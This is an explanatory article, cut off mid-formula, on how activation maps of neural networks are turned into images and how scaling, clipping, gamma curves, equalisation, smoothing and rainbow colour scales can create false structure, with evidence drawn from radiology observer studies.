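# Visualising neural network activations: contrast enhancement, image processing and the risk of false structure

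## What activations are and how they are turned into pictures

A neural network computes its output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Activation visualisation turns these numbers into images that people can inspect. A network's designers choose how it is trained but not what any activation comes to represent, and researchers visualise activations largely to find that out. Some of the images are heat maps, in which colour shows the size of a number. Others are scatter plots with one point per input, or synthetic images that strongly activate one part of the network.

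Visualising activations is older than modern deep learning. In 1991, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Jeffrey Elman plotted the path of a small network's internal state as the network read sentences word by word, projecting the state onto the directions in which its numbers varied most. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the image classifier AlexNet had learned, and found edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in the deeper ones.

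Most of these pictures need processing before they show anything, because the pattern of interest is often faint. Software has to enlarge small differences until the eye can see them, which is contrast enhancement in the broad sense. The same processing also enlarges accidental differences, so a viewer may see a pattern that the network never contained.

### Units, layers and channels

A network consists of layers of units. In the simplest case, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. A layer's activations form a vector, which can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit.

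GoogLeNet, for example, is a fairly small network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes each of its hidden layers as a cube of numbers. Two sides of the cube correspond to positions in the photograph, and the third runs over the channels. Each channel is a detector that the network applies at every position. The slice of the cube for a single channel is a flat grid called an activation map. If a channel detects floppy ears, its activation map for a photograph of a Labrador has high numbers where the ears are.

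A language model has no photograph to lay its numbers over, but the bookkeeping is similar. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector per token at every layer, the hidden state. In the usual design each layer adds something to the hidden state and passes it on, so that after layer ℓ

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, for k = 1 to ℓ, of [Attn(k) + MLP(k)].

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, Attn(k) is what layer k brings in from other tokens, and MLP(k) is what it computes for each token separately. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 20 × 768 × 12 = 184,320 numbers, not counting those inside the attention and MLP parts.

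Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that a researcher can observe every activation in a network, and that the hard part is working out what the values represent. One obstacle is quantity. Olah and colleagues found that the tens of thousands of units in GoogLeNet were far too many to show to a person, and that even the hundreds of channels were too many. The other obstacle is that the same number may have more than one meaning. Some GoogLeNet units respond to both cats and cars, so even an exact activation value from one of these units, such as 3.1, does not show which of the two was in the photograph.

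### From numbers to a picture

Someone first has to choose an input, a layer and some channels, usually keeping the largest values and leaving out the rest. Voss and colleagues make a similar selection when they display weights, and they say they do not know how much of the explanation lies in the many small values they omit.

The remaining data is usually still too much to show, so the next step is to average it or project it onto fewer dimensions. Averaging a channel over all positions keeps how strongly it responded but loses where. Adding up all channels at each position keeps where the response was but loses which channels produced it. Sums can also erase information because positive and negative values cancel. Voss and colleagues give an example from the weights of GoogLeNet, where certain units detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on.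 Fine-texture detectors two layers earlier excite such a unit in one arrangement and inhibit it in the other. When the weights are multiplied through the layer in between, the two effects add up to roughly zero, so the picture shows no connection where there are two strong ones.

Olah and colleagues projected activations using matrix factorisation, which replaces hundreds of channels with a handful of groups that reproduce the original numbers as closely as possible. Three groups can be shown as red, green and blue, as Voss and colleagues do for weights. But the groups depend on what the researcher chooses to preserve, such as the activations themselves or their effect on the output. Groups computed for one photograph also do not carry over to the next, so green in one picture may have nothing to do with green in another.

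Software then rescales the activations, because a screen typically offers 256 levels of brightness and activations have no natural upper limit. It commonly maps the smallest value to black and the largest to white. This discards absolute size, so a channel that barely responded, with values from 0.001 to 0.002, can look identical to one that responded strongly, with values from 10 to 20. Olah and colleagues restored some of this information in their own displays by sizing each cell according to the length of the activation vector at that position.

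Activation maps are also coarse. In GoogLeNet's middle layers, a map has 14 by 14 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Display software often blends neighbouring blocks into soft blobs. This hides how coarse the map is, and most of the values on the screen are then ones the network never computed. Smoothing the map before enlarging it also removes isolated peaks, some of which may have been interesting.

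The last step, assigning colours to the values, can mislead. A rainbow scale puts a visible edge between yellow and green even where the values rise evenly, and any scale with a cut-off gives the same colour to every value beyond it.

### Why a pattern may be faint

A few enormous values can make a picture faint. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes such values in transformers, the family of networks that includes nearly all language models. A handful of coordinates at a single token position reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical activation and hardly change from one input to the next. A hidden representation usually contains fewer than ten of them, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). If the typical activation is about 1 and the largest is 1,000, each of 256 grey levels spans almost 4 units,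 and practically the whole layer comes out black. A projection is little better, because the token with the enormous values creates a dominant direction in the data, which a method that looks for the largest variation is likely to find first.

Clipping massive activations before drawing the picture may be fine for display. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work in which removing them from the model made it worse, so a clipped picture leaves out something the model depends on.

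A pattern can also be faint because it spreads over many units. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the arithmetic of the hidden state singles out its individual coordinates, so a concept may correspond to any direction in the space. If a pattern of length 1 spreads evenly over 768 coordinates, each coordinate carries 1/√768, or about 0.036. A heat map of single units would barely show the pattern, while a projection onto the right direction would recover its full length. But this requires knowing the right direction, and a search through enough directions will turn up a striking one in almost any data.

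Lastly, the part of the activations that different inputs share may be much larger than the part that differs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in the language model Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of the massive-activation token kept nearly the same direction and length for inputs from quite different tasks. Seeing how two inputs differ therefore requires subtracting the shared part and magnifying the remainder, along with any noise in it.

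### Signal, noise and artefacts

The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the pattern of interest divided by the size of the random variation around it. A trained network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, so this variation comes mostly from the choice of inputs and, when comparing several networks, from their random starting weights.

Stretching the contrast makes a pattern easier to see but no better supported. If a pattern has size 0.2 and the noise around it has size 1, the ratio between them is 0.2. Multiplying every number by 50 raises the pattern to 10 and the noise to 50, so the ratio stays the same. Averaging does improve it. Over 400 independent inputs, the noise shrinks by a factor of √400 = 20, to 0.05, and the ratio rises to 4. This works only if the pattern is in the same place for every input, because otherwise averaging removes the pattern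 along with the noise.

An artefact is a visible pattern that comes from the processing, the sampling or the viewer and is absent from the thing under study. Selection alone can produce one. If one in a hundred maps of pure noise resembles a face, a researcher who looks through 500 channels will find about five faces by chance. Some cases are less clear-cut. When Olah and colleagues computed how positions in GoogLeNet influence its output, they got checkerboards, which come from a step in the network that keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and they changed the calculation to remove them. The checkerboards were a real property of the network's gradients (the rates at which the output changes as earlier numbers change), so they were an artefact only for someone who wanted to know which ideas the network had detected, and where.

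To decide whether a pattern is an artefact, researchers need something to compare it with, such as a null model, which is built to lack the structure in question. One example is the same network with random weights. Barez and colleagues describe another for probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off the activations. Researchers train the probe again on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. If a probe gets 90 per cent on the real labels and 88 per cent on the random ones, its accuracy is very little evidence that the activations encode the property. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2025 result in which a sufficiently flexible mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to whatever mechanism the researcher had in mind.

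### Present, learned and used

A pattern that survives the comparison may still support claims of quite different strength. It is present if it is in the activations. It is learned if training put it there, which is a further claim because a network's architecture gives its activations some structure even before training. It is used if the network's output depends on it.

To show that a network uses an activation, one has to change it and observe the output, because looking at it is not enough. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with a network that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one module in its first block with what the same module had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the network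 changed its answer, which shows that it uses what the module computes.

Information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. Such a network divides the image into patches and holds a vector for each, along with an extra vector, the CLS token, that gathers information for the answer. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, yet those patches had no causal influence on the output. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the object patches, but they did affect the output. The proposed explanation is that by the final layers the network has stopped passing the count from the patches to the CLS token. A picture of the final layer that coloured each patch by the count it encodes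 could therefore be accurate and still show only information that the network no longer uses.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar case in hierarchical reasoning models, which solve puzzles such as mazes. It compared removing directions that probes had found with removing random directions, and concluded that the probe directions had no special causal role. But in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing one probe direction changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of test statements, compared with 0.7 per cent for removing randomly chosen features.

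Negative results of this sort are weaker evidence than they seem, because a network may hold the same information in several places, as Barez and colleagues note. Deleting one copy may then change nothing even though the network relies on the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) says in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. In principle, the same doubt applies to the counting result, but there the patches stop having an effect exactly where the proposed explanation predicts.

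### The worry about fooling oneself

Chris Olah, the first author of the 2018 article on GoogLeNet, also co-wrote *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2024. He and Jermyn write there that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research", meaning research that relies more on looking at things than on measuring them. They don't conclude that researchers should stop looking. A change to a training method once seemed promising to their own group because of summary statistics, and they discovered that the statistics were misleading only later, when people inspected the results by eye.

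They advise trusting what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so intricate that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells seen through a microscope, which would be convincing even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and not reported them.

That seems right for cells. It helps less with a pattern that appears only after someone has clipped the outliers, subtracted the mean and stretched the remaining values, because such a pattern is rarely overwhelming and the processing could have produced it. Olah and Jermyn describe a version of this problem in saliency maps, which are heat maps that score each part of an input by its influence. Some of these maps look richly structured, but most of the structure comes from the input photograph. They say that in such cases the picture's appearance cannot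 settle the question, so one needs a separate argument or an experiment.

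## Stretching the contrast of an activation map

Image software turns an activation map into a picture with a few standard operations, most of them older than deep learning. Each enlarges some differences between cells and shrinks or discards others. The formulas are short, so a researcher can usually predict how an operation will change a map that contains only noise.

### Separate and shared scales

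The commonest operation is min-max scaling. It replaces each value x in a map with

y = (x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the map's smallest and largest values. The result runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), whatever the absolute size of the activations.

The table shows six cells from each of two example activation maps, with brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One map comes from a channel that detected nothing in a photograph, so its values are tiny and random, and the other comes from a channel that responded strongly.

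| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise map, activation | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0013 |
| Response map, activation | 0 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 6 |
| Either map on its own scale, brightness | 0 | 51 | 26 | 230 | 255 | 77 |
| Noise map on a shared scale from 0 to 20, brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response map on the shared scale, brightness | 0 | 51 | 26 | 230 | 255 | 77 |

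The noise in this example matches the response cell for cell. Real noise would not, but stretching would still make it fill the range from black to white, whereas on the shared scale it disappears.

Min-max scaling multiplies pattern and noise by the same constant, so it doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio within a map. But when each map is scaled separately, readers can no longer compare brightness between maps.

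In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) compared ways of scaling activation maps to measure how much the choice matters. Their maps show where an image network detects a concept, such as stripes. The method averages the activations for example images of the concept, subtracts the average for random images, and uses the difference to weight the network's channels before adding them up. For the comparison, they planted small tags in photographs, so that they knew exactly where each tag was, and trained a network on these images. They then drew maps for 200 images with each tag and 200 images of the same classes without it.

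Scaling each map to its own range gave maps of images without the tag an average brightness of 0.44 of the maximum for one tag and 0.27 for another. Using shared limits derived from the example images reduced these averages to 0.003 and 0.001. On images with the tag, separate scaling performed about as well as the shared limits, and its error was slightly lower for one of the tags. Testing only on images with the tag would therefore not have revealed the problem. Results for a third tag can't be used to compare the scaling methods because the network never reliably learned that tag.

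A shared scale still needs sensible limits. De Santis and colleagues set theirs using an average that gives high activations extra weight. Using the ordinary average instead more than doubled the error on tagged images.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, had the same problem with heat maps from a network that detects damaged barley grains. They drew one heat map four times, dividing it by its own maximum, the maximum over a set of heat maps, its own 99th percentile (the value that 99 per cent of the cells stay below) and the 99th percentile over the set. They recommend one fixed value for the whole set, and prefer the percentile because a few extreme values affect it less. They compared the results by eye on a single example, which is enough to show that the choice changes the picture but not to rank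 the four by accuracy.

Subtracting one map from another also requires a shared scale. If a channel's activations are twice as high in every cell for one photograph as for another, scaling the maps separately makes them identical and their difference zero. *Residual diffusion for fine-structure enhancement in low-count accelerator-based muon imaging* (2026) deals with images made from subatomic particles, but its method would suit activation maps too. It takes the 99.9th percentile of each of 50 images, adds 10 per cent to the largest, and uses the result as white for every image.

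Some researchers remove the scale on purpose. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares heat-map methods whose outputs have very different units, so it takes absolute values and min-max scales every map before scoring it. This is reasonable for comparing where each method assigns importance. But taking absolute values makes strong evidence against an answer look the same as strong evidence for it, and min-max scaling makes a map of weak values look as strong as a map of large ones.

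A shared scale is safest for comparing one channel across many images. It is less clearly right for comparing different channels, because the next layer can multiply a small activation by a large weight, so a channel that looks black beside its neighbours may still affect the output.

### Outliers and clipping

Suppose that cell 6 of the response map holds 1,000 instead of 6. Min-max scaling now gives the six cells a brightness of 0, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 255, and the response is practically invisible. Cells 4 and 5 hold 18 and 20 but round to the same brightness. Stretching the saved picture later cannot recover that difference, so any stretching should start from the activations.

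Percentile clipping is the usual remedy. It sets a lower limit L and an upper limit U, typically at percentiles of the data, moves every value outside the limits to the nearer one, and then computes

y = (x − L) / (U − L).

With limits of 0 and 20, the brightness values become 0, 51, 26, 230, 255 and 255. The response is visible again, but the cell that holds 1,000 looks the same as the one that holds 20.

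Clipping restores the contrast of noise just as effectively. If cell 6 of the noise map held 0.1, the other five cells would be almost black on the map's own scale, and the map would correctly look empty. Clipping at 0.002 would show the noise at full contrast again. Clipping deals with outliers but does not stop each map from having its own scale, so a picture can need both a clip and a shared limit.

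A 14 by 14 activation map has 196 values, so clipping at the 99th percentile affects about two of them and clipping at the 90th affects about twenty. If the object in the photograph covers the 40 strongest cells, clipping at the 90th percentile turns about half of it uniformly white.

Very low values, by contrast, can make the whole picture look bright. If the background of a map is at 0 and the object at 10, a stray cell at −40 stretches the range to 50 and lifts the background to 40/50 = 0.8. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found many such maps in the image classifiers of the time. They added up the channels of the last layer, weighted by their contribution to the chosen class, scaled the sum and drew a box around the cells above a threshold. Where the minimum was unusually low, the box tended to cover the whole photograph.

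They then compared several choices of limit, averaging over three networks. For the plain version of the method, replacing the maximum with the 90th percentile raised the localisation score on the ImageNet photographs from 62.4 to 63.6, but lowered it from 61.1 to 60.2 on a collection of bird photographs and from 60.0 to 57.2 on OpenImages. Clipping the lowest values instead raised all three scores, to 64.2, 64.3 and 60.6. The differences are modest, and clipping the lowest values was their own proposal, but the results are a reason not to assume that the values to remove are always the highest.

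The limits can also be set using the answer the map is supposed to give. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) uses a threshold to turn heat maps of medical scans into tumour outlines. For every test scan, it tries percentiles from 70 to 97 and keeps the one whose outline overlaps most with the true tumour. The heat map still has to be brightest in roughly the right place, but the outline's size is chosen using the known answer. The overlap scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these maps would mark a tumour that nobody had outlined yet.

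### When the extreme values carry the information

In transformers, the extreme values lost by clipping the top of the range may be the most informative part of the map rather than mistakes or distractions. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scored each token by how strongly its hidden state points in the direction of a concept, such as "person". Most tokens that belonged to a concept were hard to tell from tokens that did not. On one set of photographs, even in the best layers, only about 40 per cent of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it.

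Goldberg and colleagues found that the highest token scores were the most reliable evidence that a concept was present. They counted a concept as present in an input if any token's score exceeded a threshold. This generally worked best when the threshold let through only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the tokens that belonged to the concept, and lower thresholds let in too much noise. On the COCO photographs, using the highest token score gave an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens.

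They explain the tail by the way attention copies information between tokens. In their simplified model, a layer changes the gap between two tokens' scores according to

new gap = (1 + λγV) × old gap,

where λ and γ are positive constants for how strongly the layer writes and reads the concept, and V is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention. Gaps therefore grow from layer to layer, and they grow fastest among the high scores if the scores already have a long upper tail. After enough layers the highest scores even out again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models stop before that happens.

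That work tested detection rules, not pictures, so applying its results to clipping is an inference. Suppose an image has 1,000 tokens, of which 200 show a person, and the 20 strongest of these carry the reliable evidence. Clipping at the 90th percentile turns 100 tokens white, so the 20 reliable ones look the same as the other 80. Clipping at the 99th percentile is better, though it still hides the differences among the ten highest.

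Raising the lower limit looks more promising. A researcher could, for example, set black at the 98th percentile of scores from images known not to contain the concept, and leave the upper limit unchanged. The lower limit would be the same for every image, like Goldberg and colleagues' threshold. Scaling each image separately would be especially misleading here, because the highest "person" score would appear at full brightness even in an image without a person. In one of Goldberg and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the heat map for "person" lights up the same region as the one for "animal".

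Clipping massive activations still seems reasonable, even though they are also extreme, because they hardly change from one input to the next, while a concept's upper tail should appear where the concept does. Checking the same values on several other inputs should show which kind they are. The advice about the upper tail may not apply to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Using sparse autoencoder features, Goldberg and colleagues could detect concepts about equally well at every threshold they tried.

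### Logarithmic and gamma curves

A curve can make weak values visible without clipping the strong ones. After scaling a map to the range from 0 to 1, a gamma curve computes

y = x^γ,

which brightens weak values if γ is below 1. A logarithmic curve, such as

y = log(1 + cx) / log(1 + c),

is usually more drastic. With c = 999, a cell at one hundredth of the maximum appears at about a third of full brightness, and a cell at one thousandth appears at a tenth.

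*Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a gamma curve with γ = 0.75 to attention maps to find the part of an object that someone would use. A few image patches absorb a disproportionate share of the attention, and the curve is meant to amplify weak but relevant cues elsewhere. It raises a value of 0.10 to 0.18 whether that value is a cue or noise, so it can also make noise look like a cue.

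Both curves are monotone, meaning that a larger activation never becomes darker than a smaller one. Any set of cells that a threshold could select before the curve is applied can therefore still be selected afterwards with a different threshold. But apparent shapes change. A gamma curve turns a bump with the profile exp(−r²/2s²), where r is the distance from its centre and s its width, into exp(−γr²/2s²), which is a bump of the same kind with width s/√γ. The bump looks 15 per cent wider with γ = 0.75 and 41 per cent wider with γ = 0.5, although the underlying activations are unchanged.

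The curves also change where noise is visible. A curve multiplies small differences by approximately its slope at that point. With γ = 0.5, the slope is 5 at x = 0.01 and about 0.56 at x = 0.81, so noise in the dark background grows ninefold relative to equally large noise in the bright region. The signal-to-noise ratio for small differences at any one brightness stays about the same. A textured background after a logarithmic or gamma stretch is therefore not evidence that the network was doing more there.

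### Histogram equalisation

Histogram equalisation replaces each value by its rank. If F(x) is the share of cells with a value of x or less, the new brightness is

y = F(x).

The median cell becomes mid-grey, and the brightness levels become roughly equally common. The method is convenient because it does not require choosing limits.

The slope of F at any value is the density of cells there, so equalisation stretches the most common values most. In an activation map, these are often the background. Suppose 150 of a map's 196 cells are background noise between 0 and 1, and the other 46 belong to an object with values between 10 and 20. Equalisation spreads the background over brightnesses from 0 to 0.77 and squeezes the object into the range from 0.77 to 1. It also removes the empty gap between 1 and 10, which was the clearest sign of an object.

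Histogram equalisation turns the 196 different values in a map of pure noise into 196 equally spaced levels of grey, exactly as it would for a structured map. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly observes that shuffling a heat map's pixels turns its structure into salt-and-pepper noise but doesn't change any quality measure that depends only on the distribution of values. The histogram therefore cannot show whether a map has any structure to enhance. Detecting structure requires a measure of how neighbouring cells relate.

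Tětková and colleagues averaged the heat maps of several methods using a technique related to equalisation. They kept the order of the pixels in each map but replaced the values with those of a standard normal distribution. This solves the problem of incompatible units, but a nearly flat map then contributes as much contrast to the average as a map with a clear result.

The visualisation research group Aviz published examples of equalisation applied to noisy images with hidden features. The images had a roughly Gaussian distribution of brightness, so most pixels were mid-grey. Equalisation made a feature in one image easier to see, but made a feature on a dark background in another image invisible. This happens because equalisation stretches small differences in proportion to the density of pixels at that brightness. Two standard deviations from the mean, a Gaussian density is e⁻², or 14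 per cent, of its peak, so a small difference between pixels that dark gets about a seventh of the stretch that the same difference gets between mid-grey ones. The examples come from a handful of images and none is an activation map, but this effect depends only on the distribution of values.

Local equalisation computes the ranks separately for each part of the picture. In the Aviz examples, which used 256-pixel tiles, it revealed the features but removed all large-scale information. Each tile in effect has its own scale, which has the same drawback as giving each map its own scale. A tile containing only background still has a highest and a lowest rank, so its noise fills the range from black to white.

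The contrast-limited form reduces this problem by capping every histogram bar at a chosen height, spreading the excess evenly over all the bars, and computing the ranks from the result. A bar's height sets the stretch at that brightness, so a cap at three times the average height limits the gain to roughly three. Without a cap, a tile whose values span one thousandth of the full range could have its contrast multiplied by a thousand. The software also blends neighbouring tiles to hide the seams. The cap makes false texture fainter, but it also weakens real texture. A 14-by-14 map has too few cells to divide into tiles with useful histograms.

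### Smoothing, sharpening and enlarging

The operations so far adjust each cell using only its own value or rank. Smoothing replaces each cell with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so it can change the signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise is independent from cell to cell, a Gaussian filter of width σ cells reduces it by a factor of 2σ√π, which is about 7 for σ = 2.

The remaining noise is correlated between neighbouring cells, because their averages share most of their inputs. The correlation between two cells at distance d is exp(−d²/4σ²). For σ = 2 this is 0.94 for adjacent cells and 0.37 for cells four apart, so the noise forms soft blobs several cells wide. These blobs are faint, but min-max scaling after the filter stretches them to the full range from black to white. They can then look much more like detected objects than the original speckle did.

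Whether the filter helps depends on the size of the signal. A bump of width s keeps the fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of its height, so its signal-to-noise ratio changes by a factor of

2σ√π × s²/(s² + σ²).

This is largest when the filter is as wide as the bump (σ = s). For s = σ = 2, the ratio increases by a factor of about 3.5. For a response confined to a single cell, the same filter reduces the ratio to 0.28 of its original value. The calculation somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because neighbouring cells in an activation map respond to overlapping parts of the photograph and their noise is rarely independent even before filtering.

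*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) is an extreme case. It asked GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, to name points of interest in 33 images. Software drew a disk with a radius of 40 pixels at each point, blurred the disks with a filter of width 60 and scaled the result. Each point becomes a blob about 150 pixels across at half its peak intensity. The model's answers determine where the blobs appear, the software determines their size and softness, and no activation is involved.

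The blur was meant to make the maps comparable with heat maps of human gaze, which also consist of blurred points but whose blur has a physical basis. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, used a width of one degree of the visual field, about 35 pixels in their setup, to reflect the eye tracker's error and the area that a person sees sharply at once. Even so, they warn that the width can substantially change how well a predicted map scores. Activation maps often have no comparable measurement to set the width, so a researcher can increase it until the picture looks convincing.

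Sharpening works in the opposite direction. The common form, unsharp masking, subtracts a blurred copy and adds back a multiple of what is left:

y = x + a(x − blur(x)).

Sharpening with a = 1 and a blur of width 2 almost doubles independent noise, because nearly all of it survives the subtraction. A broad bump of width 6 grows by only 10 per cent, so its signal-to-noise ratio falls to about 0.56 of the original. Sharpening also creates false dark and bright lines along real edges. If the values step from 0 to 10, the blurred copy passes through 5 at the step, so the sharpened values drop to nearly −5 on one side and rise to nearly 15 on the other. Aviz shows an extreme example that uses a filter to keep only fine detail, then an automatic stretch. The hidden feature stands out clearly, but little else of the original image remains.

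Enlarging a coarse map by interpolation adds smoothness that was not in the original. Between two neighbouring cells with values a and b, bilinear interpolation computes (1 − t)a + tb, where t runs from 0 at the first cell to 1 at the second. In GoogLeNet's 14-by-14 maps, one bright cell becomes a peak that slopes away over 16 pixels on each side. Applying a threshold then gives the peak a smooth outline, although the network's map contains no outline at that resolution. Showing the original square cells avoids this. De Santis and colleagues switched off the blur in the pictures that compare their scalings, so the differences would be easier to see.

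### False colour

False colour assigns a colour to each value. Like a gamma curve, it works cell by cell, but most colour scales are not monotone in brightness, which can create edges.

The rainbow scale known as jet runs from dark blue through cyan, yellow and red to dark red. A standard formula estimates a colour's brightness as 0.299 times its red component plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. By this estimate, jet starts at 0.06, rises to 0.89 at yellow, five eighths of the way along, and falls to 0.15 at the end. A smooth bump in the activations therefore appears as a dark red centre inside a bright yellow ring, whereas on a grey scale it has no ring. Brightness also changes about three times as fast between blue and cyan as between cyan and yellow, so equal steps in the activations look like a sharp transition in one place and a plateau in another.

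The brightness of jet rises and falls by a total of 1.57 over its length, compared with 1 for a plain grey scale, so jet should increase the total edge strength of a typical picture by roughly half. Śluzek (2025) reports a similar figure in *A New Technique for Enhanced Monochrome Visualization of Non-Visual Data*. He coloured 132 infrared, X-ray, MRI and ultrasound images with jet and converted them back to grey with the same brightness formula. Their total edge strength was on average 1.5 times that of the originals. This is evidence that the extra edges are on the screen, but not that viewers mistake them for boundaries in the data.

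Śluzek wanted to exploit such effects. His method also colours an image and turns it back into grey, but it sets each pixel's new brightness according to how much its colour differs from its neighbours' colours. Three evaluators compared the results of nine colour scales with those of eight standard operations and chose the two versions of each image in which they could see the most detail. Four of the colour scales, led by jet, accounted for 90 per cent of their choices, and histogram equalisation for 0.3 per cent.

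The evaluators judged how easily they could see details, and nobody checked whether the details were real. The numerical measures don't check this either. One of them adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so doubling the contrast of pure noise would double the score. Śluzek acknowledges that the conversion to grey can introduce faint false edges in nearly uniform regions, and he averages 15 randomised conversions to suppress them. Averaging suppresses edges that appear in random places, but it cannot remove those that the colour scale produces in the same place every time.

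Colour may not matter for every task. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) cites earlier work suggesting that the precision of a heat map's encoding may have little effect on how well people perform perceptual tasks with it. Jet will probably be fine for someone who only wants to know which half of a photograph a channel responds to. It becomes a problem when the claim is about a boundary, a ring or a plateau.

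Śluzek argues that in X-rays and similar images, grey levels matter less than the visibility of the parts. For photographs of natural scenes, he recommends only colour scales that rise steadily from dark to light. Activation maps need the same restriction because their brightness represents the values the researcher wants to read.

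## What observers see in contrast-enhanced images

Radiologists have tested contrast enhancement on human viewers since at least the 1980s. They often add an artificial lesion to some scans of healthy tissue, so that they know which scans contain one. These tests measure whether a filter helps people find faint patterns, and some also measure how often people report a pattern that isn't there.

### Artificial lesions in real scans

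In one mammography experiment, 20 students looked for simulated spiculations, thin lines that can be a sign of cancer when they appear with a mass. Each X-ray of dense breast tissue contained one line, at one of four contrast levels, and the students reported its orientation. They saw unprocessed images and images processed with contrast-limited local equalisation, using nine combinations of region size and cap. Two combinations, both with a region size of 32, improved detection.

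The students had to pick one of four orientations, so they could not raise their scores just by reporting lines more readily. But the method succeeded at two of nine settings, and those results need repeating on new images. It also did less well with another kind of lesion. Hemminger, Zong and colleagues (2001), in *Improving the Detection of Simulated Masses in Mammograms*, found that even the best contrast-limited settings were no better than leaving the images unprocessed. Windowing, which is what radiologists call clipping between two limits, did help when the software chose the limits from the image's histogram.

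Scale may explain the difference. The X-rays had pixels 0.05 millimetres wide, so a region 32 pixels wide measures 1.6 millimetres. This is wide enough to bring out a thin line, but many masses are larger, and equalising inside a mass removes the contrast between it and its surroundings.

In an earlier test on chest CT scans, Zimmerman, Pizer and colleagues (1988) compared windowing with local equalisation without a cap (*An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Adaptive Histogram Equalization for Contrast Enhancement*). They added faint blobs to images at two sites in the lungs and two in the mediastinum, the region between the lungs. Three physicians each rated 1,280 images on a five-step scale from "definitely not present" to "probably present". The physicians adjusted the window themselves, and then saw a copy of the blob and crosshairs marking where it might be.

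Zimmerman and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a viewer shown one image with the lesion and one without can tell which is which, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After they pooled the two sites in each region, they had 18 comparisons between the methods. Only one showed a difference of more than 2.5 standard deviations, and it favoured windowing.

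With a weaker criterion of 1.5 standard deviations, each method did better once in the lungs, with seven draws. In the mediastinum, windowing did better five times, with four draws. Zimmerman and colleagues think windowing probably has some advantage where noise limits how far the contrast can be stretched, as it does in the mediastinum. They did not test unprocessed images, so their results cannot show whether either method is better than leaving the scan alone. A later experiment, *A psychophysical comparison of two methods for adaptive histogram equalization*, found no difference between local equalisation with and without a cap.

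Reducing noise had a clearer benefit in a recent test. Brandão, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based image restoration targeting higher-dose digital mammography*, modelled the noise of a particular X-ray machine and removed enough of it to imitate an image taken with twice the radiation. Six breast radiologists chose which of four regions contained a simulated cluster of tiny calcium deposits. The researchers adjusted the clusters' contrast for each radiologist to make the task about equally hard for everyone. The radiologists were correct 78.3 per cent of the time with the original images and 84.3 per cent with the restored ones, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

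The restored image contains no new measurement of the breast, so the gain must come from making existing information easier to see. The gain also depends on a good model of the noise, which is rarely available for activation maps.

### Hits, false alarms and the decision threshold

Outside such experiments, viewers usually look at one picture and decide whether it contains a pattern. A "yes" is a hit if the pattern is there and a false alarm if it isn't. An enhancement can raise the number of hits by making the pattern easier to distinguish from noise, or merely by making viewers more willing to say yes.

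Signal detection theory separates the two effects. In its simplest form, every image gives the viewer some amount of evidence, x. For images without the pattern, x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For images with the pattern, it varies around a higher mean, d′, with the same spread. The viewer says yes when x exceeds a threshold, k. If both distributions are normal, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − k) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−k),

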